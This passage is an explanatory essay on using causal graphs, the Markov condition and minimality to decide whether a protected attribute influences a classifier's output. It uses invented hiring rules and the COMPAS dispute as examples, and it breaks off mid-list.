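# Causal graphs for fairness: the Markov condition, minimality, and whether a protected attribute influences an algorithm's output

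## What a causal graph says about a classifier

A classifier is an algorithm that sorts cases into categories. A bank may use one to identify loan applicants likely to repay, and a court may use one to identify defendants likely to reoffend. Law or morals often restrict unequal treatment based on traits such as race, sex or disability, which researchers on algorithmic fairness call protected attributes. These researchers often find that two groups receive different outputs from the same algorithm, which raises the question of whether the protected attribute played any part in producing the difference.

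The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found the same imbalance in the same records, which cover 6,150 black and white defendants. However, this difference does not by itself show that race influenced the scores.

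An invented example shows how much the two can differ. An employer receives equal numbers of applications from group 0 and group 1. The variable A records an applicant's group, and X records whether the applicant holds a certain qualification, which 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 hold. The employer considers three automatic rules.

| Rule | Accepts | Acceptance rate, group 0 | Acceptance rate, group 1 |
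|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | the qualified | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Rule 2 | the qualified and everyone in group 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Rule 3 | every qualified member of group 1 and a random half of the qualified members of group 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Anyone who can read the rules can see that Rules 2 and 3 use A and Rule 1 does not. Someone who has only the acceptance rates would probably be wrong about Rules 1 and 3. Rule 1 produces a gap of 30 percentage points without using A, while Rule 3 produces no gap even though it rejects half the qualified applicants from group 0 because of their group.

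### Points, arrows and probabilities

A and X are random variables: each takes one of several values, with a probability for each value. Two random variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other as they were. A and X are not independent, since 45% of all applicants hold the qualification but only 30% of group 1 do. Conditional independence is the same idea with something else already known. The output, for which the usual symbol is Ŷ ("Y-hat"), is conditionally independent of A given X if

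P(Ŷ | A, X) = P(Ŷ | X),

that is, if the group carries no further information about the output once the qualification is known. Under Rule 1 this holds: all the qualified get in and none of the unqualified do, whatever their group. Under Rule 3 the pattern flips. A and Ŷ are independent overall, at 0.3 for both groups, but among the qualified the acceptance rate is 0.5 for group 0 and 1 for group 1.

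A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, represents variables as points joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The terms for how variables are related come from genealogy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. In the graph A → X → Ŷ, A is a parent of X and X is a parent of Ŷ. Both X and Ŷ are descendants of A, because a directed path, one whose arrows all point the same way, runs from A to each.

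One use of such a graph is as a Bayesian network, which gives each variable a table of its probabilities given its parents. Multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of any combination of values. For A → X, the table for A gives each group a probability of 0.5, and the table for X gives the probability of being qualified as 0.3 in group 1 and 0.6 in the other group. The probability of drawing a qualified member of group 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The reversed graph, X → A, gives the same probabilities with different tables. In these, 45% of applicants are qualified and one third of the qualified belong to group 1, so the probability is again 0.45 × 1/3 = 0.15. The two networks summarize the probabilities equally well, and neither arrow need represent a cause.

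An arrow in a causal graph means that one variable directly causes the other, so its direction affects what happens when somebody intervenes. Intervening on X means setting its value from outside, written do(X = x), and it removes every arrow into X from the graph. Suppose a training programme gives every applicant the qualification. If A → X is the right graph, the groups stay as they were, and P(A = 0 | do(X = 1)) is one half. By contrast, P(A = 0 | X = 1) is two thirds, because two thirds of the applicants observed to be qualified come from group 0. If X → A were the right graph, the programme would move people from one group into the other, which is absurd. The two graphs give the same recorded probabilities and differ only in their causal meaning.

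*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) gives two conditions for treating the arrows of a Bayesian network as direct causal influences. The first is the Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known. The second is minimality, which excludes redundant arrows.

### Where the classifier goes

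*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) represents a classifier's output, Ŷ, as a node with no children whose parents are the classifier's inputs. This has become the usual approach. Ŷ is unusual because anyone who has the classifier's code can in principle look up its causes, whereas researchers have to argue about the causes of income or education. An input that the program reads and then ignores does not count as a cause, at least under the Stanford Encyclopedia's convention, which leaves out of a variable's equation anything that makes no difference to it.

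The true outcome that the classifier is meant to predict has its own point, Y. In the hiring example, Y = 1 for an applicant who would do the job well if hired. Y and Ŷ are separate points because the classifier can be wrong and because A may be connected with each of them in a different way.

In some causal graphs, Ŷ has children. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Lam (2024) draws an employment graph in which a person's qualifications affect their recorded experience and education, these affect the decision on the résumé, and the decision affects an outcome such as staff turnover. The arrow from decision to outcome is needed because a person must be hired before they can leave the job. In the hiring example, Y is defined as how an applicant would perform if hired. The employer's decision does not change this, so the graph needs no arrow from Ŷ to Y.

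### Direct and total influence

A directly influences Ŷ if the graph needs an arrow from A to Ŷ, meaning that changing A while holding the other drawn causes of Ŷ fixed can change Ŷ, or at least its probability. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, quotes the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 definition, which requires only that this happen for at least one setting of the other variables. One setting is enough because causes often work together. A full tank won't start a motor with a dead battery, but fuel is still a direct cause of the motor's starting. Similarly, under Rule 2, group makes no difference for qualified applicants but decides the outcome for unqualified ones, so an auditor who tried the rule only on qualified applicants would miss the influence. Under Rule 3, group matters only for qualified applicants, whose chance of acceptance is 0.5 in group 0 and 1 in group 1.

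Total influence is the effect of A on Ŷ along all directed paths together:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)).

(Counterfactual fairness, a definition from the same literature, applies a similar comparison to a single person.) The three rules alone do not determine this number, because it also depends on why the groups differ in their qualifications. If belonging to group 1 keeps people out of the schools that award the qualification, the graph has the arrow A → X. If instead a third factor affects both group and qualification, and there is no arrow between them, setting A would leave everyone's chance of being qualified at 0.45.

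| Rule | Direct influence of A? | Total influence if A → X | Total influence if A and X only share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | no | −0.3 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | yes | −0.7 | −0.55 |
| Rule 3 | yes | 0 | +0.225 |

Di Bello and colleagues give examples of both situations, with a criminal trial as the classifier. In the first, the court treats youth as evidence of guilt, and members of one religion in the county happen to be younger because of migration patterns. Conviction rates then differ by religion, but changing a defendant's religion would not change their age, so religion has no influence on the verdict. In the second, the court relies on low income and childhood exposure to violence, which are both more common among minorities because of hiring discrimination and neglect of poor neighbourhoods. Minority status then influences the verdict indirectly, although the court never considers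 it.

Whether that indirect influence is unfair is a moral question that we can't answer from the graph. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) gives a strict definition, under which a classifier is fair only if it can be written as a function of variables that can't be reached by following arrows from the protected features. Rule 1 fails this test if A → X and passes if A and X only share a cause, even though the rule and every recorded number are the same in both cases.

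The zero for Rule 3 comes from two influences that offset each other. If A → X, membership in group 1 lowers an applicant's chance of being qualified but raises a qualified applicant's chance of acceptance, and the numbers in the example make the two effects equal in size. Lam describes affirmative action as a direct effect that cancels an indirect one. A rule can therefore use A even when A's total influence on the output is zero.

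A cause is "direct" only relative to the variables in the graph. Suppose the program behind Rule 2 first computes a score from A and X, then accepts everyone above a threshold. If the graph includes the score, the arrow from A goes to the score, and A is only an indirect cause of Ŷ. Omitting a variable can instead make an indirect cause direct. If we remove X from Rule 1's graph, A → X → Ŷ, setting A still changes the acceptance rate from 0.6 to 0.3. The smaller graph therefore needs an arrow A → Ŷ, even though Rule 1 doesn't use A as an input. A sensible convention is to include all of the classifier's inputs and none of its internal steps. An arrow from A to Ŷ then means that the algorithm uses the protected attribute in the ordinary sense of "uses".

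Deleting A from the inputs removes that arrow but may not remove A's influence. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach ineffective because other features often predict the protected attribute. A variable that carries information about A and can stand in for it is a proxy. Even the qualification in the hiring example is a weak proxy, because two thirds of the people who hold it come from group 0.

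### Three criteria that need only the records

Outsiders can seldom read an algorithm's code. Hardt and colleagues use this point to argue for criteria that depend only on the joint probabilities of A, Y and Ŷ, which they call oblivious. Kilbertus and colleagues use the term observational for criteria that may also depend on the recorded features. Three such criteria dominate the literature, and *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) still builds its analysis on them.

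Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates, or in other words that Ŷ be independent of A:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Rule 3 satisfies demographic parity, and Rules 1 and 2 do not. Demographic parity is therefore an unreliable test of whether a rule uses A, since Rule 1 fails it without using A and Rule 3 passes it while using A. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work, also criticize it as a standard of fairness because an employer could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages accepted match.

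Equalized odds requires that Ŷ be independent of A given the true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires that people who would do the job well have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, and that the same holds for people who would not. Whether a hiring rule meets this requirement depends on how Y relates to X. Suppose first that all the qualified applicants, and only they, would do the job well. Rule 1 then makes no mistakes and satisfies equalized odds. Rule 2 violates it by accepting every unsuitable applicant from group 0 and none from group 1. Rule 3 violates it by accepting half the suitable applicants from group 0 and all of those from group 1. The rules that violate equalized odds are therefore exactly the ones that use A, but this match depends on the assumption. Suppose instead that the qualification is a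 good but imperfect sign, so that in either group 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified would do well. Rule 1 now accepts 86% of the suitable applicants from group 0 and 63% of those from group 1, so it violates equalized odds even though it does not use A.

Predictive parity turns the conditioning around. Among those whom the algorithm accepts, the same share must turn out well in each group:

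P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1).

With the imperfect qualification, 80% of the people Rules 1 and 3 accept from each group would do well. Only Rule 2 violates predictive parity, since 56% of the people it accepts from group 0 would do well, compared with 80% from group 1. Rule 3 therefore satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity while treating equally qualified people differently by group.

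*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists predictive parity as another name for sufficiency, the requirement that Y be independent of A given Ŷ. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) treat sufficiency as the stronger requirement because it also covers the people the algorithm rejects. Predictive parity has the narrower meaning here. If all qualified applicants would do well and no others would, Rule 3 satisfies predictive parity but not sufficiency, because three in seven of the applicants it rejects from group 0 are suitable and none of those it rejects from group 1 are.

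In the COMPAS dispute the two sides relied on different criteria. ProPublica pointed to unequal error rates, which violate equalized odds, and the company behind the tool, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both could be right, by way of an identity that holds within each group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In the Broward County records, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because p differs, if PPV is the same for both groups and some high-risk predictions are wrong, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across the groups. The identity involves only race, scores and outcomes, so it holds whether or not the score takes race as an input.

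## The Markov condition: what the arrows imply about probabilities

Under the Markov condition, each variable in a graph is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. In Rule 1's graph, A → X → Ŷ, the condition places no constraint on A, because X and Ŷ are both its descendants, or on X, because its only non-descendant is its parent, A. The condition therefore requires only that Ŷ be independent of A given X. Rule 1 meets this requirement, and Rules 2 and 3 do not.

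An equivalent form of the condition is the factorisation, the product that a Bayesian network uses to give the probability of any combination of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ).

The symbol paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of the i-th variable. For Rule 1 the product is P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Ŷ | X). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* derives this form from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any variables in any order and here gives P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Ŷ | A, X). If causes come before their effects in the ordering, the Markov condition lets us condition each variable only on its parents, so P(Ŷ | A, X) becomes P(Ŷ | X).

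Under Rule 3, the deletion gives a wrong answer. The rule accepts two thirds of all qualified applicants, so the shortened product for the share of applicants who are qualified, accepted and from group 0 is 0.5 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.2. The true share is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

*Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *Causality* (2009), presents the factorisation partly as a way to save space. A full table of probabilities for twenty yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries, but eighty numbers are enough if no variable has more than two parents. The chapter also explains that probabilities factorise along a graph exactly when they could have come from a process that picks each variable's value at random, with probabilities that depend only on the values of its parents.

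### Reading independences off the graph

The Markov condition directly states only the independences that hold given a variable's parents, but these imply others. Pearl's rule for finding them is d-separation, where the d stands for "directional". A path here is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way each arrow points. A set of variables Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, and whether it blocks a path depends on how the arrows meet at the variables along it.

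In a chain such as A → X → Ŷ, the first and last variables can be dependent, but they become independent once we condition on the middle variable, that is, look only at cases where it has the same value. Under Rule 1, group therefore gives no information about the output once we condition on the qualification.

In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause. The trial in which the court treats youth as evidence of guilt has the graph religion ← migration → age → verdict. Religion and age are dependent in that county, but not among people with the same migration history. Conditioning on age blocks the path from religion to the verdict, because age is the middle of the chain migration → age → verdict, so conviction rates do not differ by religion among defendants of the same age.

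A collider is a variable that two arrows on a path point into. It blocks the path unless we condition on it or on one of its descendants. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups, 0 and 1, have committed an offence. The police arrest half the offenders in both groups, and in group 1 they also arrest 10% of the innocent people. Group and offending are independent in the population, but both affect arrest, so arrest is a collider. Everyone arrested from group 0 is an offender, compared with 36% of those arrested from group 1. Someone who studied only arrest records would find a strong association between group and offending that does not exist in the population.

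If Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z under every probability distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for the graph. If it does not, they are dependent given Z under at least some of those distributions. Pearl's chapter adds that they are dependent under almost all of them, because independence along an open path requires the probabilities to balance exactly. The equal acceptance rates under Rule 3 are an example of such a balance.

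### Why the condition should hold

So far the condition is only a relation between a graph and some probabilities. The main reason to expect it of a causal graph comes from models in which every variable is a function of its parents and a noise term of its own. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, write such a model as

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Nᵢ),

with all the noise terms independent of one another. In the hiring example, the noise term for X covers everything besides group that decides whether a person obtains the qualification, such as money, health and luck. Rule 1 needs no noise term for Ŷ. A rule that admitted half the qualified applicants by lottery would need one, namely the lottery draw.

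A variable's non-descendants, including its parents, depend only on other variables' noise terms, so its own noise term is independent of all of them together. Once we fix the parents' values, the variable can vary only with its own noise, which carries no information about the other non-descendants, so the Markov condition holds. In the lottery version of Rule 1, two qualified applicants can receive different outputs only because of the draw, which does not depend on their group.

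The causal Markov condition is the further claim that the graph of the actual causal relations satisfies the Markov condition for the actual probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims that go by this name. Pearl uses it for the theorem about functions and independent noise. He believes that large-scale systems are deterministic, and that a model satisfies the condition once it includes enough variables for the remaining causes to be independent. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who developed the other leading account, treat the condition as an empirical assumption about well-chosen variables. They defend it partly by pointing out that randomised trials depend on it. A trial can show that a drug works only if random assignment to an ineffective drug would be independent of recovery.

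The causal version of the Markov condition rules out dependence that has no causal explanation. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, states this idea as a principle named after the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two quantities are correlated, one causes the other or they share a cause. So if Ŷ depends on A even among applicants with the same recorded inputs, some causal connection between Ŷ and A must bypass those inputs. That connection could be the code reading A or something else.

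### Why extra arrows always pass

Suppose someone suspects Rule 1 of using group and adds the arrow A → Ŷ to its graph. The new graph joins every pair of variables, and its factorisation is the chain rule, P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Ŷ | A, X), which holds for any probabilities. So the graph with the false arrow satisfies the Markov condition, as the correct graph does. The condition only requires independences, and adding an arrow never adds to those requirements. Records that violate the condition can show that a graph has too few arrows, but the condition alone cannot show that a graph has too many, so minimality is needed to rule out the extra ones.

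The condition also leaves the direction of some arrows undetermined. Two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents are not joined. Pearl's chapter credits this theorem to Thomas Verma and Pearl. The graphs A → X → Ŷ, A ← X ← Ŷ and A ← X → Ŷ therefore imply the same independences. This is a smaller problem for a classifier than elsewhere in social science. The employer decides after the applicant has or has not earned the qualification, so no arrow can run from Ŷ back to X.

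### Omitted causes

Deriving the Markov condition from functions and noise requires the noise terms to be independent, and an omitted common cause makes them dependent. A set of variables is causally sufficient if it leaves out no common cause of two variables in it. As Papineau stresses, this requires much less than including every cause. The lottery draw, for example, affects only Ŷ, so a researcher can safely leave it out.

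Some omitted common causes don't matter to the question of whether a classifier uses A. Suppose the graph leaves out a factor that affects both group (A) and qualification (X). A and X are then dependent although no arrow joins them, which violates the Markov condition. But every path from A to Ŷ still goes through X, so Rule 1's output remains independent of A given X.

Omitting a variable from the graph is harmful when the variable connects A to Ŷ by a path that bypasses the recorded inputs, as calendar time can. Suppose an employer accepts all qualified applicants one year and a random half of them the next, because business is slow. Group 0 supplies 200 qualified applicants in the first year and 100 in the second, while group 1 supplies 100 and then 200. In the pooled records, the employer accepted 83% of qualified applicants from group 0 and 67% of those from group 1, although it treated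 the groups alike in both years. The difference disappears when the year is added to the graph and the groups are compared within each year.

A more common problem is probably that the code reads an input missing from the records. Suppose the employer's program accepts applicants who are qualified and live within an hour of the office. In group 0, 80% of applicants live that close, compared with 40% in group 1, and within each group distance is independent of qualification. The program never reads A. An auditor receives a file with each applicant's group, qualification and result, but no address.

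| Applicants compared | Acceptance rate, group 0 | Acceptance rate, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, any address | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qualified and living nearby | 1 | 1 |
| Qualified and living far away | 0 | 0 |
| Unqualified | 0 | 0 |

The auditor can compute only the first and last rows. Among the qualified, Ŷ depends heavily on A, so the records violate the Markov condition for A → X → Ŷ. The records would look the same if the program read A and accepted a random 80% of the qualified applicants from group 0 and a random 40% of those from group 1. If the file included the address, the dependence would disappear after conditioning on it as well.

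The auditor also cannot tell from the file whether A influences the output. If housing discrimination keeps members of group 1 out of nearby districts, A affects the address and the address affects the output. In a graph without the address, that influence becomes an arrow from A to Ŷ, which is correct for those variables but does not mean that the code reads A. If group and address merely share a cause, such as the region where a person's family settled, changing A while holding the qualification fixed would not change the output. A coarsely recorded input can produce the same confusion. If the program reads an exact exam score but the file contains only "pass" or "fail", scores among those who passed may still differ by group.

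Spirtes (1991), in *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables*, proves that some patterns among measured variables establish causation even if there are hidden causes. Suppose group and distance from the nearest college are independent of each other, each is correlated with the qualification, and each is independent of the output conditional on the qualification. By his theorem, the qualification must be a cause of the output. If the qualification and the output had a hidden common cause, the qualification would be a collider, and conditioning on it would make group and the output dependent. However, the theorem assumes faithfulness, meaning that no independence comes from effects that happen to cancel. A correlation between two variables can never establish whether one causes the other if nothing else is measured.

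Variables that are tied together by definition pose a separate problem. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24. These quantities are dependent, but nobody can change one without changing another, so the usual idea of a cause with its own independent noise does not apply. A lender's file that lists the shares of an applicant's income from wages, benefits and investments has the same problem.

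### Selection

Many fairness datasets cover only people selected by an earlier decision. Police records cover people the police stopped or arrested, and personnel files cover people the firm hired. If the earlier decision depended on the protected attribute and on something else, that decision is a collider, and everyone who uses the dataset conditions on it.

Suppose half the applicants in each group interview well. A manager hires everyone from group 0 but only the good interviewees from group 1. Later a program promotes every employee with a good interview score. The program would choose half of each group if it were applied to all the applicants, but among the employees it promotes half of group 0 and all of group 1. The manager's bias against group 1 produced the whole difference, but an auditor who has only a list of employees' groups and promotions might well conclude that the program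 favours group 1.

Fawkes (2025), in *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that almost every application of fair machine learning, viewed causally, involves selection of this kind. He concludes that most causal effects are then unidentified, so even unlimited records would be compatible with more than one value of the effect. This is a serious problem for estimating the total influence of race on a score from a file of arrested people.

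Selection is less of a problem for the narrower question of whether the program itself reads A. An auditor who had the interview scores would find that employees with the same score receive the same result in both groups. Selection on A and the recorded inputs does not create a dependence between A and Ŷ given those inputs, but selection that depends on the output can. For example, if a lottery accepts half the qualified applicants from each group, and half of those rejected from group 1 then ask the firm to delete their data, the acceptance rate among the qualified people left in the file is 50% for group 0 and 67% for group 1.

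### The chemical factory

The failures above all come from incomplete graphs or selected data. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raises the more basic objection that even a complete and correct causal graph can violate the Markov condition. *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation* (Gebharter and Retzlaff, 2018) gives a numerical version of her best-known example, a chemical factory. When the factory runs, it makes both its product and a pollutant 80% of the time, and otherwise makes neither. The factory is the only common cause, and neither substance causes the other. Given that the factory is running, the Markov condition requires the two substances to be independent, so both should appear 64% of the time and the product should appear alone 16% of the time. In the example, both appear 80% of the time and the product never appears alone.

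Hausman and Woodward (1999) defend the condition in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. They reply to the factory example that its graph omits an intermediate cause, the firing of the chemical process. Running the factory makes the process fire with probability 0.8, and the firing then determines both substances, so they are independent given whether it occurred. Gebharter and Retzlaff report that Cartwright answered that her example never included such a step. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues against another possible reply, that the substances share a second, hidden common cause. Such a cause would normally keep them correlated even with the factory switched off, and they are not. Glymour responded by asking where this factory is, since not much follows from one that doesn't exist.

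Hausman and Woodward also gave a general argument that the condition is implicit in the idea that causes are means of manipulating their effects, so anyone who rejects the condition must reject that idea too. Cartwright criticised the argument in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (2002). Hausman and Woodward conceded gaps in it and rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004) added that violations would amount to spontaneous correlations, which people who think of causes as means of manipulation do not expect. Cartwright replied in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that their proof was invalid. She also held that its premise was that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

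Later writers have mostly taken the counterexamples more seriously, partly because some come from physics rather than an imaginary factory. Measurements on pairs of entangled particles are correlated in ways that no state of their common source can explain. Schurz, in *Interactive Causes* (2017), therefore revises the condition to allow common causes that leave their effects dependent. Gebharter and Retzlaff prefer to keep the condition and add a non-causal connection to the graph. In their view, a law or background rule about how something divides into parts links the effects once the cause occurs. When a stone breaks in two, for example, the masses of the pieces must add up to the mass of the stone.

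Papineau accepts that the proof from functions and noise fails without determinism, because undetermined effects could be coordinated with one another even if all their causes were independent. He thinks this seldom matters in practice, since entangled particles normally lose their coordination by interacting with their surroundings long before anyone measures them. This seems a good enough reason to keep using the condition for people, jobs and loans, but it makes the condition a reliable generalisation about such systems rather than a truth about causation itself.

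The objection hardly applies to a classifier whose code is known. The output is by construction a function of the inputs and any random numbers the program draws, so the theorem covers the arrows into Ŷ whether or not the rest of the world is deterministic. A case like the factory can arise if a program produces two outputs from one random draw. A university might use a single lottery to decide both who gets a place and who gets a scholarship, and the two results would then be correlated among applicants with identical inputs. In that case, Hausman and Woodward's missing intermediate cause is a line of the program, and a researcher can add it to the graph.

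The random draws have to be independent of the applicants' traits. Programs usually compute random numbers from a starting value. If that value comes from the application number, and one group tends to apply earlier, the draws may not be independent of group. A fixed number of places can cause a similar problem, because each applicant's result then depends on who else applied, and one group may tend to apply in more crowded rounds. Someone who has read the code can look for both problems. But the arrows between A and X describe schools, neighbourhoods and labour markets, which are outside the code, so the Markov condition remains an assumption for that part of the graph.

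## Minimality: when an arrow has to be there

Zhang and Spirtes point out in *The three faces of faithfulness* (2015) that the Markov condition alone cannot rule out any arrow, because adding an arrow never breaks it. An auditor who assumed nothing else could sometimes show that a hiring program uses group, but could never show that it does not. Assuming minimality as well makes this possible, because it excludes arrows that can be removed without breaking the Markov condition.

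The usual definition comes from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. In Spirtes's form, a graph satisfies minimality if it satisfies the Markov condition but would stop satisfying it if we deleted any one of its arrows. Gebharter and Schurz, in *How Occam’s Razor Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation*, use a version that allows deleting several arrows at once, but the two versions agree. If we could delete several arrows without breaking the Markov condition, we could put all but one of them back, because adding an arrow never breaks the condition. The original graph would then still satisfy the Markov condition with a single arrow missing, so it would fail Spirtes's version too.

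Rule 1 accepts all qualified applicants and no others, and its graph is A → X → Ŷ. If we add the arrow A → Ŷ, the larger graph satisfies the Markov condition but not minimality, because we can delete the new arrow and the condition still holds. We cannot also delete either of the original arrows. Without X → Ŷ, the Markov condition would require the output to be independent of everything else, but the output depends on qualification. Without A → X, it would require group and qualification to be independent, but 60% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified. The original graph is therefore minimal.

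### A test for a single arrow

We don't have to check the whole graph to find out whether an arrow can go. Take any arrow V → W in a graph that satisfies the Markov condition, and let R be W's other parents. Deleting the arrow breaks the Markov condition exactly when W depends on V given R, that is, when

P(w | v, r) ≠ P(w | v′, r)

for some value w, some setting r of the other parents, and two values v and v′ that both occur together with r.

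For the first half of the proof, suppose that W is independent of V given R. The factorisation has one factor for each variable, and deleting V → W changes only the factor for W, from P(w | v, r) to P(w | r). These are equal by the independence, so the product still equals the joint distribution and the smaller graph satisfies the Markov condition.

Now suppose the smaller graph satisfies the Markov condition. In that graph W's parents are R alone, and V is not a descendant of W, because a path of arrows from W back to V would have formed a loop with the arrow we deleted. So by the Markov condition, W is independent of V given R. If W depends on V given R, then the smaller graph violates the Markov condition and the arrow has to stay.

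Gebharter and Schurz call an arrow that passes this test productive, and they prove that a graph is minimal exactly when all its arrows are productive. *Shaking the causal tree* (Martinelli, Soares-Pinto and Rodrigues, 2022) states minimality directly in terms of the test.

Dependence at one setting of the other parents is enough to require the arrow, just as one setting is enough in Woodward's definition of a direct cause. The test must condition only on the other parents, not on other variables in the data. Suppose an employer accepts half the qualified applicants from each group by lottery, then sends a newsletter to everyone it accepted and to everyone in group 0. Among the qualified applicants who receive the newsletter, the employer accepted half of those from group 0 and all of those from group 1. Conditioning on the newsletter as well as the qualification would therefore show a strong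 dependence between group and output. This dependence arises because the newsletter is a collider, so the graph needs no arrow A → Ŷ.

### Pearl-minimality and faithfulness

Judea Pearl's version of minimality compares graphs by the independences they imply rather than by their arrows. A graph is Pearl-minimal if it satisfies the Markov condition and no other graph that does so implies all the same independences and more. Faithfulness requires that the graph imply every independence in the probabilities. In *Causal Razors*, Wai-yin Lam (2023) includes all three among eleven conditions that researchers use to narrow down the possible graphs, and shows that faithfulness implies Pearl-minimality, which implies minimality. In *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning*, Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2024) also state that Pearl-minimality implies minimality, and credit the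 result to Forster and colleagues (2018).

The first implication holds because a faithful graph already implies every independence in the probabilities. A graph that implied more would imply an independence that does not hold, and so would violate the Markov condition.

For the second, suppose a graph is not minimal, so we can delete some arrow V → W and keep the Markov condition. Deleting an arrow opens no new paths, so the smaller graph implies every independence the larger one does. It also implies that W is independent of V given W's other parents. The larger graph does not imply this, because conditioning on other variables never blocks the arrow from V to W. The smaller graph therefore implies strictly more independences, so the larger one is not Pearl-minimal.

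Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose a second employer receives equal numbers of applicants from the two groups, and half of each group holds the qualification, so group and qualification are independent. The employer considers two rules. Rule 2 accepts anyone who is qualified or in group 0, and a new crossed rule accepts the qualified from group 0 and the unqualified from group 1. The first three rows of the table follow the pattern of one of Lam's examples.

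| Rule | Graph | Minimal? | Pearl-minimal? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 | A → Ŷ ← X | yes | yes | yes |
| Rule 2 | the same, with A → X added | no | no | no |
| Rule 2 | Ŷ → A, Ŷ → X and A → X | yes | no | no |
| Crossed rule | A → Ŷ ← X | yes | yes | no |

The third graph is absurd as an account of hiring, since it makes the employer's decision a cause of the applicant's group. It is minimal all the same. Each of its arrows passes the test, because under Rule 2 group depends on output, and qualification depends on output given group and on group given output. Minimality removes idle arrows from a graph, but it does not say which way the others should point or guarantee that the graph has as few arrows as possible. The correct graph for Rule 2 has two arrows and this one has three. (Lam calls the requirement that no graph satisfying the Markov condition have fewer arrows frugality,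 and it lies between faithfulness and Pearl-minimality in strength.)

The crossed rule resembles that of the employer Hardt and colleagues imagined when criticizing demographic parity. It accepts half of each group, half of the qualified and half of the unqualified. Neither an applicant's group nor whether they hold the qualification helps predict the result on its own, but the two together determine it. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, and Martinelli and colleagues use it to show that faithfulness can fail where minimality holds. The independence of A and Ŷ does not follow from the graph A → Ŷ ← X, but the graph still needs the arrow A → Ŷ because group determines the result among applicants with the same qualification status.

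Martinelli and colleagues argue that such cases are common wherever causes work jointly. In one of their examples, an output has three inputs and stays independent of one of them no matter how often another overrides the remaining two. This still requires one of the inputs to take each of its two values exactly half the time, but for an attribute such as sex, an even or nearly even split is plausible.

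Zhang and Spirtes discuss adjacency-faithfulness, a condition slightly weaker than faithfulness. It requires two variables joined by an arrow to be dependent whatever other variables we condition on, including none. Minimality requires only that they be dependent given the other parents of the variable the arrow points to. Anyone who infers from equal acceptance rates that an employer ignores group membership is relying, probably without knowing it, on something like adjacency-faithfulness.

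Most researchers who accept the Markov condition regard faithfulness as the more doubtful assumption. Lam gives the example of contraceptive pills, which slightly raise the risk of stroke but also prevent pregnancy, itself a risk factor for stroke. If the two effects balanced exactly, women on the pill would have strokes as often as other women, and faithfulness would fail. Minimality would still hold, because the pills raise the risk among women who are not pregnant. A common defence of faithfulness is that an exact balance has probability zero if the strengths of effects can vary freely. Lam cites the reply that systems can develop such a balance when they settle into an equilibrium over a long time. An employer who adjusts a rule until the acceptance rates match, as under Rule 3, creates such a balance on purpose.

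### The rule for a classifier

People inferring causes from data alone need strong conditions, partly because they don't know which way the arrows point. With a classifier, every arrow between an input and Ŷ must point to Ŷ, because the output comes after the inputs.

Let X now stand for all the inputs other than A, however many there are, and draw a graph of A, the variables in X, and Ŷ. Suppose that:

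- the records include every input;
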